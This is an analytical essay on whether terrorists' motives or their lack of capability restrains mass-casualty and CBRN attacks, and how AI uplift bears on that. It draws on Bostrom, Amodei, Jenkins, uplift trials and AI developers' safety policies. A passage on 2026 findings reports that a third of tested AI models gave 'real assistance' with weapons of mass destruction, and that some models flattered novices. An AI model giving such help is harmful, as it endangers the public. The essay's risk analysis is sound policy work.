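# Terrorist motives and mass-casualty violence: does greater capability change the threat?

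## What the question is and the terms it needs

Mass-casualty violence is violence meant to kill or injure many people. Those who commit it include members of terrorist organisations, people who act alone for a cause, and mass shooters with a private grievance. Nearly all of them have used guns, bombs or vehicles. A much smaller number have tried chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

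By 2025 several AI companies were warning that their models would soon give novices real help in making known biological threats (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). These warnings rest on a claim that more people will be able to kill on a vast scale and an assumption that some of those people would want to. If the assumption holds, the danger rises with the number of people who have the ability, but it barely changes if almost nobody who gains the ability would use it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, had hardly discussed who would use the means of mass killing if they had them.

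### Capability, motive and intent

Capability is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and organisation needed to carry out a particular kind of attack. Being able to buy a rifle gives a person the capability for a shooting but not for starting an epidemic. Uplift is how much a new tool increases a person or group's capability beyond what they could already do without it. The same chatbot might therefore give a novice a good deal of uplift and a trained virologist very little. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised discussions in which experts found uplift in biology hard to measure, partly because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and struggle to write down.

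A motive is a person's or group's reason for violence, such as a political aim, revenge, fame or a wish to die. An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about whom one may harm, how and for what end. Intent is a decision to attempt a particular kind of harm, which may or may not follow from a motive or an ideology.

In real cases, these do not always occur together. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had fought his town for years over zoning and fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through the town for more than two hours, wrecking buildings, and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents who sympathised with him said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone. If they are right, he had a strong motive for violence but no intent to kill. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has an ideology without that intent: its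 members think the planet would be better off without people, but they reject violence and coercion as means to that end. At Columbine High School in 1999, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold intended to kill far more people than the 13 they did. If their largest bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines intent more loosely, as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective", which covers both the wish and the decision to act. In its sample sentence, the content of extremist websites is possible evidence of intent. If intent means only a decision to act, a website full of violent fantasy is evidence of motive or ideology but doesn't show that anyone has decided to act. The difference matters when counting dangerous people, because far more people voice a wish than act on it. DHS also usefully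 distinguishes an adversary, who may have intent without capability, from a threat, which has both.

### Terrorism and other mass murder

Governments and scholars have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, but most definitions describe violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or other ideological cause. Mass murder without such a cause can look the same from outside and kill as many people, but the killer wants revenge, notoriety or death.

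Most political groups have reason to show restraint, because an atrocity can alienate their constituency, the people they claim to act for and whose support they need. Torres adds that nationalist, separatist, anarchist and Marxist terrorists generally need civilisation to survive, because they want to run it or reform it. Even a suicide bomber typically dies to help the group survive. Apocalyptic groups are a partial exception, since they expect a final battle and worry less about offending supporters. A man with a grudge against his school or his town has no constituency to lose. He also tends to lack an organisation, funds and colleagues, so the people least restrained by politics are often the least capable. That may be the main reason analysts worry more about a tool that helps individuals than one that helps organisations.

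The word "terrorist" is often used for killers both with and without a political aim. Righetti uses "lone wolf terrorist" for an individual or a group of up to five who aim to cause harm without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. His definition does not require a political aim. His examples include Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had an elaborate political programme, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators suspected of posting the anthrax letters of 2001. "Lone attacker" is a safer term for anyone who plans and carries out violence without direction from a group, whatever the reason.

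A world-ending motive, a wish to kill all or most of humanity or to destroy civilisation, is rarer than any of these. Some authors call it omnicidal. To isolate this motive, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to place no value on surviving and also want everybody else dead. States and political terrorists mostly fail the first condition. Some sects have sought mass suicide and others something close to universal slaughter, but Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. Torres does think that a few individuals, including Harris and Klebold, would have pressed the button, but this is a guess and hard to check because both teenagers are dead. Most warnings about AI and weapons depend only on somebody wanting to kill thousands, which falls far short of a world-ending motive.

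### CBRN weapons and weapons of mass destruction

People often use "CBRN weapon" and "weapon of mass destruction" as synonyms, and the confusion distorts any reading of the record. A weapon of mass destruction, as the term is useful here, is a CBRN weapon that works well enough to kill on a large scale. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, count only nuclear weapons as belonging to this class without question. With chemical, biological and radiological weapons, it depends on the amount, the type and the sophistication of the particular attack. (Their own threshold is a little wider than deaths alone, and takes in social disruption or economic damage beyond that of all but the largest conventional attacks.)

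They also distinguish a harm agent, which is the toxic chemical, microbe or radioactive material, from a weapon, which combines the agent with a means of delivery. States that build such weapons almost always develop the two together. For a terrorist group, delivery is often a second obstacle after getting the agent, and the death toll depends almost entirely on delivery. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had made the nerve agent sarin but released it crudely when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. By Ackerman and Jacome's count, the attack killed 12 people and injured more than 1,000.

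Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, count at least 558 recorded terrorist incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and judge that most would not qualify as the use of a genuine weapon of mass destruction. That total is a poor measure of how many people have wanted mass death. An attacker may choose poison because it is easy to deliver covertly, because it causes fear out of proportion to the casualties, or because it raises his standing among rivals. Some of the attackers surely did want mass death but lacked the skill, and the total doesn't separate them from the rest.

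### Motive and ability in the same hands

An attack requires someone who both wants to carry it out and is able to. Torres calls this the "agent-tool coupling" and illustrates it with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but they almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warmongers. World Y is the more dangerous of the two, so counting weapons is not enough to judge the threat.

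Security analysts express threat as a multiplication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the formula "Threat = Intent × Capability". DHS multiplies the likelihood that someone attempts an attack by the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. In its example, there is a 5% chance of an attempt, a 10% chance that staff fail to stop it and a 30% chance that security equipment then fails too, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.15%. If any of the three chances were zero, the chance of a successful attack would also be zero.

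A population can be treated the same way, here with invented numbers. Suppose that among a million people, 10 want to commit mass killing and 1,000 are able to. If wanting and ability are independent, meaning that able people are as likely as anyone else to want to commit mass killing, then each of the 10 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able, and the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. If a new tool raises the number of able people to 100,000, each of the 10 has a one-in-ten chance, and the expected number rises to 1. The chance that the population contains at least one such person rises from about 1% to about 65%.

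Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Assumption about the million people | Expected number both willing and able, with 1,000 able | The same, with 100,000 able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 want mass killing, independently of ability | 0.01 | 1 |
| Nobody wants mass killing | 0 | 0 |
| 10 want it; the original 1,000 able people are a tenth as inclined as the average | 0.001 | about 0.99 |
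| 10 want it; the original 1,000 are ten times as inclined as the average | 0.1 | about 1.1 |

If nobody wants mass killing, uplift changes nothing. If people who are already capable of it are less inclined to it than others, perhaps because long training screens out unstable people or gives people something to lose, the starting figure is lower and the same uplift multiplies it by almost a thousand instead of a hundred. If capable people are more inclined, because those who want mass death learn how to cause it, much of the danger is already present and uplift multiplies it by only eleven.

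The table also assumes that the new ability is distributed at random. A tool that works for anyone who asks would be worse, since the 10 people who want mass death have more reason to ask than other people do. In the extreme case, all 10 become able, and the expected number is 10. The outcome could also be better than random if people who want mass death are unusually bad at long, patient projects, because the tool would then mostly help people who were never going to misuse it.

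Which people to worry about depends partly on how hard an attack remains. In Sandberg and Nelson's model (*Who Should We Fear More*, 2020), an attacker must complete a chain of steps, and powerful actors are rare while weak ones are common. When the chain is long, the most likely culprit is still a powerful actor. When it is shorter, weak actors quickly become the likely source. Uplift can therefore change what kind of person is capable of an attack as well as how many people are, and a finding about the motives of states or large organisations may be a poor guide to the motives of those who become newly capable.

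These calculations don't cover accidents. Torres thinks that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would ever cause one on purpose, and a tool that gave many people access to dangerous biology would raise the risk of accidents even if none of them meant harm.

A deeper problem with multiplying intent by capability is that each can change the other. The Federation of American Scientists warns that formulas of this type are rules of thumb whose terms are not always independent, because attackers adapt. DHS notes that a measure that makes an adversary less confident of success may lead them to drop the plan, delay it or switch to another target or method. Someone who thinks an attack is impossible may never form the intent to carry it out. This makes the history hard to interpret. Attempts at biological mass murder have been rare, and according to Righetti the most common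 explanation is that such attacks are technically difficult and, partly for that reason, seldom tried. But attempts would also be rare if hardly anybody wanted to make them.

### Three views

The capability view is that enough people already want mass death that only a lack of means keeps attacks rare, so a tool that spreads the means sharply raises the danger. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states this view plainly, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar argument. The motive view is that hardly anyone wants mass death, even among violent extremists, so spreading the means changes little. The matching view is that the danger comes from particular pairings of attacker and tool, which Ackerman and Jacome call "terrorist-technology dyads", and depends on whether the attacker in each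 pairing would notice the tool, want it and succeed with it.

These views are not strict rivals. Ackerman and Jacome hold the matching view and also observe that most terrorists are conservative in their choice of weapons and copy one another, which is a main support of the motive view. Where the views do conflict, the disagreement is largely about facts:

- How many people want to kill thousands, as opposed to a particular enemy or a few dozen strangers? The capability view needs this number to be well above zero, though in a world of eight billion people it can still be a tiny fraction.
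- When groups that did want mass death fell short, was it for lack of skill, or did they lose interest, run out of time or find that guns and bombs served them better?
- Are people with the relevant training less inclined to mass murder than everyone else, and if so, is it the training that makes the difference?
- Who gets the uplift? Help for a lone novice and help for a funded organisation with a laboratory are different dangers, and evidence about one doesn't transfer easily to the other.
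- Does the number of people who want mass death stay put when the means become easier to get, or do some people start to want it because they can?

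## The view that lack of capability is the main restraint

The fear that technology will put mass killing within reach of individuals is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century had mostly required rare materials, guarded information or large programmes, which kept them out of private hands. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, engineered organisms and some machines could also copy themselves, so a single release might keep spreading.

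Joy hardly asked how many extreme individuals there are. He recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, spreads a plague in revenge, and remarked that the world was lucky Ted Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician. In both examples, the person already wants to kill, and only his training varies. Joy's warning was also early, because even Amodei, who admires Joy's essay, thinks making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, although the materials are much easier to get 25 years later.

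### Some people in any large population

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses motive in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. He argues that people in that world would destroy many cities, and that civilisation would probably not survive. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen as possible reasons. The group is therefore wider than people who want to end the world, since an extortionist presumably wants to survive and be paid.

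Bostrom says that the existence of such people "almost follows from the law of large numbers". If a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of being motivated this way, a large enough population will contain a few who are. He finds it plausible that such people make up more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom's "one in a million" is a judgement about human variety with no data behind it, and the law of large numbers can't supply the figure. It implies only that the share of such people in a large population will be close to the underlying chance, whatever that is. If the chance is one in a million and a million people have the means, the probability that at least one of them is willing is about 63%. If the chance is one in a billion, the probability is about 0.1%. If all eight billion people had the means, even a one-in-a-billion chance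 would yield eight willing users on average. The argument is therefore very strong for a technology that almost everyone could use, and much weaker for one that requires a science degree and six months of free time.

Probably the best point in favour of the capability view is that the risk depends less on the exact number of willing people than one might expect. Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, or how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of six tenfold ranges, from one person up to a million, halving the number of willing people moves them down by about 0.3 of one range (the base-10 logarithm of 2), and 0.3 divided by 6 is 5%. With three tenfold ranges the answer is 10%. By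 the same arithmetic, an estimate of the willing that is ten times too high would overstate the risk by between a sixth and a third, which is a real error but would not eliminate the danger.

The calculation applies only to technologies that let an average individual kill at least a million people, and it assumes that the number of people willing to do so starts well inside the range that matters. It is not reassuring if there are thousands of such people, but it gives no reason to think that there are that many.

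In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that many people in the technology industry believe small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking, but that he had yet to see anyone produce data showing such a trend. This is a fair comment on the past, but it is less relevant to a sudden change in what people can do, because a trend line would show that change only after it had happened.

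Holden Karnofsky applied the argument to AI in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he says that few people know how to produce a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer both know how and would want to. He cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome, but notes that the witness was relatively worried and that others might give a lower number. An AI model that could stand in for a human expert would give every determined user an expert adviser.

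Combining Karnofsky's figure with Bostrom's shows why this view is persuasive. If one person in a million is willing and 30,000 people are able, and the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI raised the number of able people to 100 million (an invented figure, and a small fraction of the world's graduates), the expected number would be 100. But Karnofsky adds that good enough controls on materials, such as synthetic DNA, could make the weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

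### Amodei's argument

The fullest recent version is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Dario Amodei published in January 2026. He starts from Joy's essay, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability. While only a few highly trained people have the ability, the risk from individuals and small groups stays fairly low.
2. Ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Kaczynski and Ivins became famous because they were so unusual.
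3. AI breaks the correlation. A model that can coach a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a computer problem, lifts the "disturbed loner" to the level of the virologist without giving him the virologist's reasons for restraint.
4. There may be many such loners. If they have an easy way to kill millions, then sooner or later one of them will use it.

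Amodei then raises what he calls the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen made, that bad actors may not use a model for an attack even if it could help them. Biological weapons may not appeal to them because the attacker might well infect himself, the method has little to do with the military fantasies many violent people have, and particular victims are hard to target. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience, even with an AI to guide them.

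He adds in a footnote that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings took over in the 1990s and 2000s, although no change in technology explains the switch. This supports the objection more than it supports his argument, because if killers choose their methods by imitation, a new and deadlier method could go unused for a long time.

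Amodei replies that the rarity of the motive is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Loners' motives can change, sometimes for no reason, and ideological terrorists are often patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. At some point someone will probably want to kill as many people as possible, and biological weapons would suit that aim. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give attackers a motive they lack now. Even if the motive is rare, it has to arise only once. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes feasible, but his claim is about the risk across millions of people over several years.

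### Where the argument is strong and where it isn't

The negative correlation is an assumption about character, and Amodei offers no measurements for it. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is the obvious evidence against it. He answers that if only capable people can carry out a difficult attack, those who succeed will be capable even if most people with the motive are not. This answer works well for samples of successful attackers, but less well for samples that include people who failed or never got far. An engineering degree is also very different from skill with viruses, so education in general could correlate positively with extremism while training in virology correlated negatively.

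People who already have the training offer another test. Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

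The lack of cases among people with biology doctorates is only weak evidence against the capability view. At 10,000 doctorates a year, 25 years produces 250,000 people. If one in a million of them wanted mass death, the expected number would be 0.25, so we should expect to see no cases. Zero cases among 250,000 people rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 80,000, and even that assumes every one of them could have carried out an attack. The record is therefore compatible with Bostrom's figure and with a figure a thousand times lower. It does suggest that very few biologists are willing to cause mass death, which Amodei already grants.

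The claim that a wish to kill millions "only has to materialize once" is the weakest part of the argument, at least as people usually repeat it, because the wish alone doesn't produce a successful attack. It has to survive the choice of a method, months of tedious work, the risk of arrest and many technical failures. If 100 people had the wish and each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of getting through all that, the chance of an attack would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection about patience and the point about rarity don't cancel out. The need for patience can greatly lower each person's odds of success, but it would be a mistake to assume that it eliminates the risk or has no effect on it.

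Amodei's reply is stronger on whether attackers will keep preferring the same weapons. If they follow fashion in choosing weapons, and fashions change for no visible reason, their preference for guns could end. Bostrom makes a similar point about his imaginary bombs. After the first attack, everyone would know it could be done, and more people would think of doing it. The hijackers are a weaker example. They show that ideologically committed people will spend a long time preparing, but they had a chosen enemy and an organisation behind them, and the loner in step 3 has neither.

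### Past failures as evidence

Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, reached a similar conclusion in a different way in the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Much of his article is about how the threat of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction was hyped. The Bush administration became preoccupied with it after 2001, but over the next two decades terrorists produced only crude versions of these weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the blasts caused all the deaths, not the chlorine. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its mustard gas was weak. Several jihadists tried to make ricin, but none of those Bergen describes managed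 to use it. He infers that terrorists failed "because the barriers to entry were so high", and he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably lower those barriers.

The cases support the claim that money, territory and scientists were not enough for those who tried, including Aum Shinrikyo, which had recruited many scientists. They are much weaker evidence that a lack of capability restrains everyone else, because a lack of interest would also keep attempts rare. Batalis told Transformer that history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it very hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge has been stopping people.

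Bergen also gives some of the best evidence against his own conclusion. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, roughly ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Bergen writes that attackers stay with guns and vehicles because these are easy and they work. If so, making biological weapons easier to acquire would change the behaviour only of those who want to kill far more people than a rifle can, or who want the particular terror of a disease.

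His view of who would benefit is also nearly the reverse of Amodei's. Amodei worries that AI will help people who lack education and discipline, while Bergen worries that terrorist groups recruit educated young men, often engineers, who will know how to use the new tools. Both could be right, but a safeguard or test designed around a novice may miss a team of engineers. Bergen finds this alarm more credible than the one in 2002 mainly because it comes from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians. Those leaders know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what terrorists want.

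### How much uplift anyone has shown

The capability view applies to the present only if AI already changes what people can do. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare a group using an AI model with a similar group working without it.

In the best-known trial in a real laboratory, AI gave novices no significant advantage. As Transformer reported in February 2026, the nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks with the help of either a leading model from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. If the groups were about equal in size, four or five people in each finished, which is too few to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The trial is better evidence that novices found the work very hard than that AI was useless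 to them. It is also dated, since the models tested are now well over a year old.

Tests of knowledge have gone the other way:

| Test | Who or what took it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 model against expert virologists with internet access | The model outscored 94% of the experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems |
| Trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, March 2026 | Novices with several leading models, against novices with ordinary internet search | Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions |
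| Active Site trial, February 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory, with or without a mid-2025 model | No significant difference |

This account of the March trial comes from Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Together these results suggest that AI had greatly improved novices' ability to find information before it did much to improve their ability to make anything. Producing something in a laboratory is also only part of an attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapons is less well understood, and most evaluations do not cover it.

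The companies rate the danger higher than the Active Site trial suggests. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 indicated that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft. He thought that, without safeguards, models were approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

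In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of enabling novices to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 at Level 3, judging that Level 4 was unnecessary, though the company was unsure how uplift in tests carries over to the real world. When Google and Anthropic had experts probe Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but tended to confuse novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. All three companies have since released considerably stronger models, so these ratings are better read as a minimum for current models' knowledge.

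Findings from the summer of 2026 suggest that AI systems are becoming more capable and that their safeguards are patchy. Bergen cites a study published in July by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the researchers called "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack with one. In June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned publicly that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. In August, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. The viruses were harmless to people and potentially useful against bacteria, and the work still needed a specialised laboratory.

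None of this measures how often a person with a harmful aim, working alone with a 2026 model, would succeed. But it would be wrong to keep citing the Active Site result as if it settled the matter. The direction of change is clear, and the uplift to novices is probably larger now than it was in mid-2025.

Amodei's version of the argument is weaker if AI helps experts more than novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices; a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. If the interviewees are right, the correlation in step 2 largely holds, because the extra capability would go mainly to people who, by Amodei's own account, rarely want to use it. He also says that experts might cause greater destruction than before, but that is a separate danger,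 and its size depends directly on how many experts have the motive.

### Safety policies that specify skill

The capability view has shaped how AI companies decide when a model is dangerous. Most leading developers have published policies built on what Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), calls tripwires. Under these policies, a company must have certain protections in place before releasing a model that reaches a certain capability. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for chemical and biological weapons describes the attacker by education, time and money, but not by motive. In the earlier paper he suggests an attacker with a college education, no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and roughly a 10% chance of success with the model's help.

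Company policies follow the same pattern. James Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the phrases that twelve developers used for potential attackers in policies current in April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats they include these:

| Developer | Whom the policy describes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
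| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; also experts, non-state actors and "terrorists" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Microsoft | People with a science or engineering education, and experts with a doctorate |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, alone or in groups, with differing resources |
| Amazon | "A non-subject matter expert" |

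"Terrorists" is the closest any of these comes to a motive, but the label covers people with very different aims. Several other developers describe no attacker at all. Zhang objects to this vagueness because a test means little unless one knows whom it is meant to represent. He proposes describing every potential attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. None of these is motive, though time horizon comes nearest, since how long people will keep at a difficult project depends partly on how much they want the result.

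There are good reasons to leave motive out of a threshold. A company can test whether its model helps a biology undergraduate, but it has no comparable test for how many of its users want to start an epidemic, and it can't reliably identify those users in advance. If even a handful exist among hundreds of millions of customers, it is probably right to assume, when deciding whether to put a safeguard on a model, that one of them will use it.

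The assumption that lack of capability is the main restraint on terrorists is a poor basis for judging how likely an attack is, or which attacks deserve the most attention. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for concentrating on weapons of mass destruction when terrorists have easier uses of AI within reach. Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, that "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict the relevant information.

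## The view that lack of motive is the main restraint

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2008). The line became a widely accepted maxim and still sums up the motive view. Jenkins recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that experts at the time were mostly arguing over whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb if they got hold of the material. He had no expertise in bomb design, so he looked at why terrorists would want one.

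### Violence as bargaining

Jenkins's *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) argued that wide-scale destruction was not the main threat. *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977) gave the reasoning in more detail. Terrorists typically want to draw attention to a cause and create alarm, and so gain some political leverage. A handful of violent deaths can do that, while thousands may serve the group's goals no better and could turn the population against it. Nuclear terrorism was attractive mainly because of the fear attached to the word "nuclear", which a group could exploit with a well-publicised hoax or a failed attack on a power station. Of the 288 threats and violent incidents recorded at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975, 240 were bomb threats.

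Even a working bomb would be a poor bargaining tool. Jenkins could not see how a group could use one to win political gains in proportion to its destructive power. To change a government's policy permanently, the group would have to keep up the threat indefinitely without being discovered or betrayed. If it won a homeland, the victims of its blackmail could retaliate against the population there. No government would agree to abolish itself. This part of the argument is stronger than the maxim because it holds even for people with no moral qualms about mass killing, but it applies only to groups that want something a government could give them.

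Jenkins also thought that terrorists in the 1970s restrained themselves because they worried that large-scale indiscriminate violence would tarnish their image, alienate the people they claimed to represent, split their group and provoke a crackdown that might destroy it. A split could start, for example, when leaders ask for help in killing thousands of strangers. A member who joined to free a province may then leave the group or talk to the police.

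The political scientist Martha Crenshaw reached a compatible view in the 1980s. As she recalled in an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), she argued that an organisation using terrorism faces many of the same problems as any other political organisation, and that treating its members as madmen explains little. She had no detailed research to support this at the time, though other scholars have since added a good deal of data. Crenshaw also noted that groups with the same ideology are often rivals, which complicates the case for restraint because rivals may need to outdo each other to be noticed.

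Jenkins's best evidence in 1977 was that terrorists had not killed as many people as they already could with conventional weapons. Some bombers of that decade even telephoned warnings to their potential victims, according to the Los Angeles Times. If a group holds back when it has the technical means to kill more people, giving it greater means won't automatically lead it to do so.

The argument did only moderately well as a forecast. In a report covered by the Los Angeles Times (1985), Jenkins still thought it unlikely that terrorists would use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because killing large numbers of people would not advance most groups' aims. Most experts polled that year predicted chemical terrorism by the end of the century, and Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack proved them right. Jenkins was wrong about use, but the consequences were less severe than people had imagined, so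 he was closer to right about scale. This offers little support for his reasoning about motive, though, because crude delivery limited the deaths.

### The "new terrorism"

Almost twenty years after the Los Alamos meeting, Bruce Hoffman, who had learned the subject from Jenkins at RAND, challenged the maxim (Miller, *Catastrophe Update*). The historian Walter Laqueur wrote of "a radical transformation, if not a revolution, in the character of terrorism" (quoted in *Questioning the Concept*). They and others described a "new terrorism" that had dropped the old limits. Asal and Blum (2005) summarise the reasoning in *Holy Terror and Mass Killings?*. Older groups could hope for a place at the negotiating table one day, whereas the new ones believe they are fighting a global or even cosmic battle against evil. They therefore have less need of a constituency and are more willing to cause large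 numbers of casualties.

Jenkins largely came round. RAND's *This Time It Is Different* (2001), which he wrote in the month of the September 11 attacks, put the erosion of restraint down to religious fanaticism replacing ideology. A few years later Jenkins, in *The New Age of Terrorism*, revised the maxim: many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He thought that jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary. By then he had a longer list of causes:

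- Long, brutal conflicts had worn away restraint.
- The more squeamish members had dropped out.
- Terrorism had become so common that it took more bodies to make the headlines.
- Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political agendas.

Only the last of these is the "new terrorism" thesis. The point about headlines is a stronger objection to the original maxim, because it doesn't require motives to have changed. A group that wants only an audience will kill more people once the audience has grown used to killing. If so, the maxim described how much killing it took to get attention in 1975. By Jenkins's count, the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001.

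Critics of the "new terrorism" idea doubted that much had changed. Tucker (2001) argued that the supposed novelties (loose networks, amateur members and a greater willingness to cause mass casualties) did not necessarily make terrorism more dangerous. He thought the critical question was whether anyone was using it strategically. Many religious groups do, including Hezbollah and Hamas, which have both used violence for recognisable political ends such as driving out foreign troops or disrupting a peace process. Even the most fanatical jihadists, Jenkins noted, argue about how many Muslim bystanders they may kill and whether beheadings are counterproductive, which they would have no reason to do if they had no constituency.

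Critics also argue that the old terrorists were not so restrained. French anarchists bombed restaurants in the 1880s because the middle classes ate there. During the Algerian war of independence, the National Liberation Front left bombs in cafés, on beaches and in football stadiums. A far-right bomb at Bologna railway station killed 85 people in 1980. These cases are a good reply to Laqueur and Hoffman, but they also weaken the motive view. If the anarchists would have killed more people with better bombs, their low death tolls are evidence of poor bombs, which supports the capability view.

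Crenshaw said in September 2026 that scholars have not settled whether technology or ideology determines terrorists' methods, or whether groups simply switch methods when governments block their old ones. She thinks the answer matters for judging whether terrorists will adopt AI. She also described the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 as showing a willingness to commit atrocities and accept the outrage that followed. The attack is hard to reconcile with the argument that groups hold back to keep the support of a constituency, because Hamas had a constituency and still killed civilians in large numbers. The need for support restrains a group only as far as its supporters would object, and they may not object to the killing of an enemy.

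### Simple means that few people use

One argument for the motive view doesn't depend on any theory of what terrorists want. Simple, cheap ways to kill many people have long existed, but people rarely use them. If many people wanted to cause mass death, they would not need new technology to do it.

The essayist Gwern developed this argument in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* in 2009. Gwern points out that the most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero, even though groups often spend considerable resources. Attackers prepare badly and favour harder methods, such as bombing, over easier and far more destructive ones. Gwern concludes that either terrorists are stupid or killing is not their main priority.

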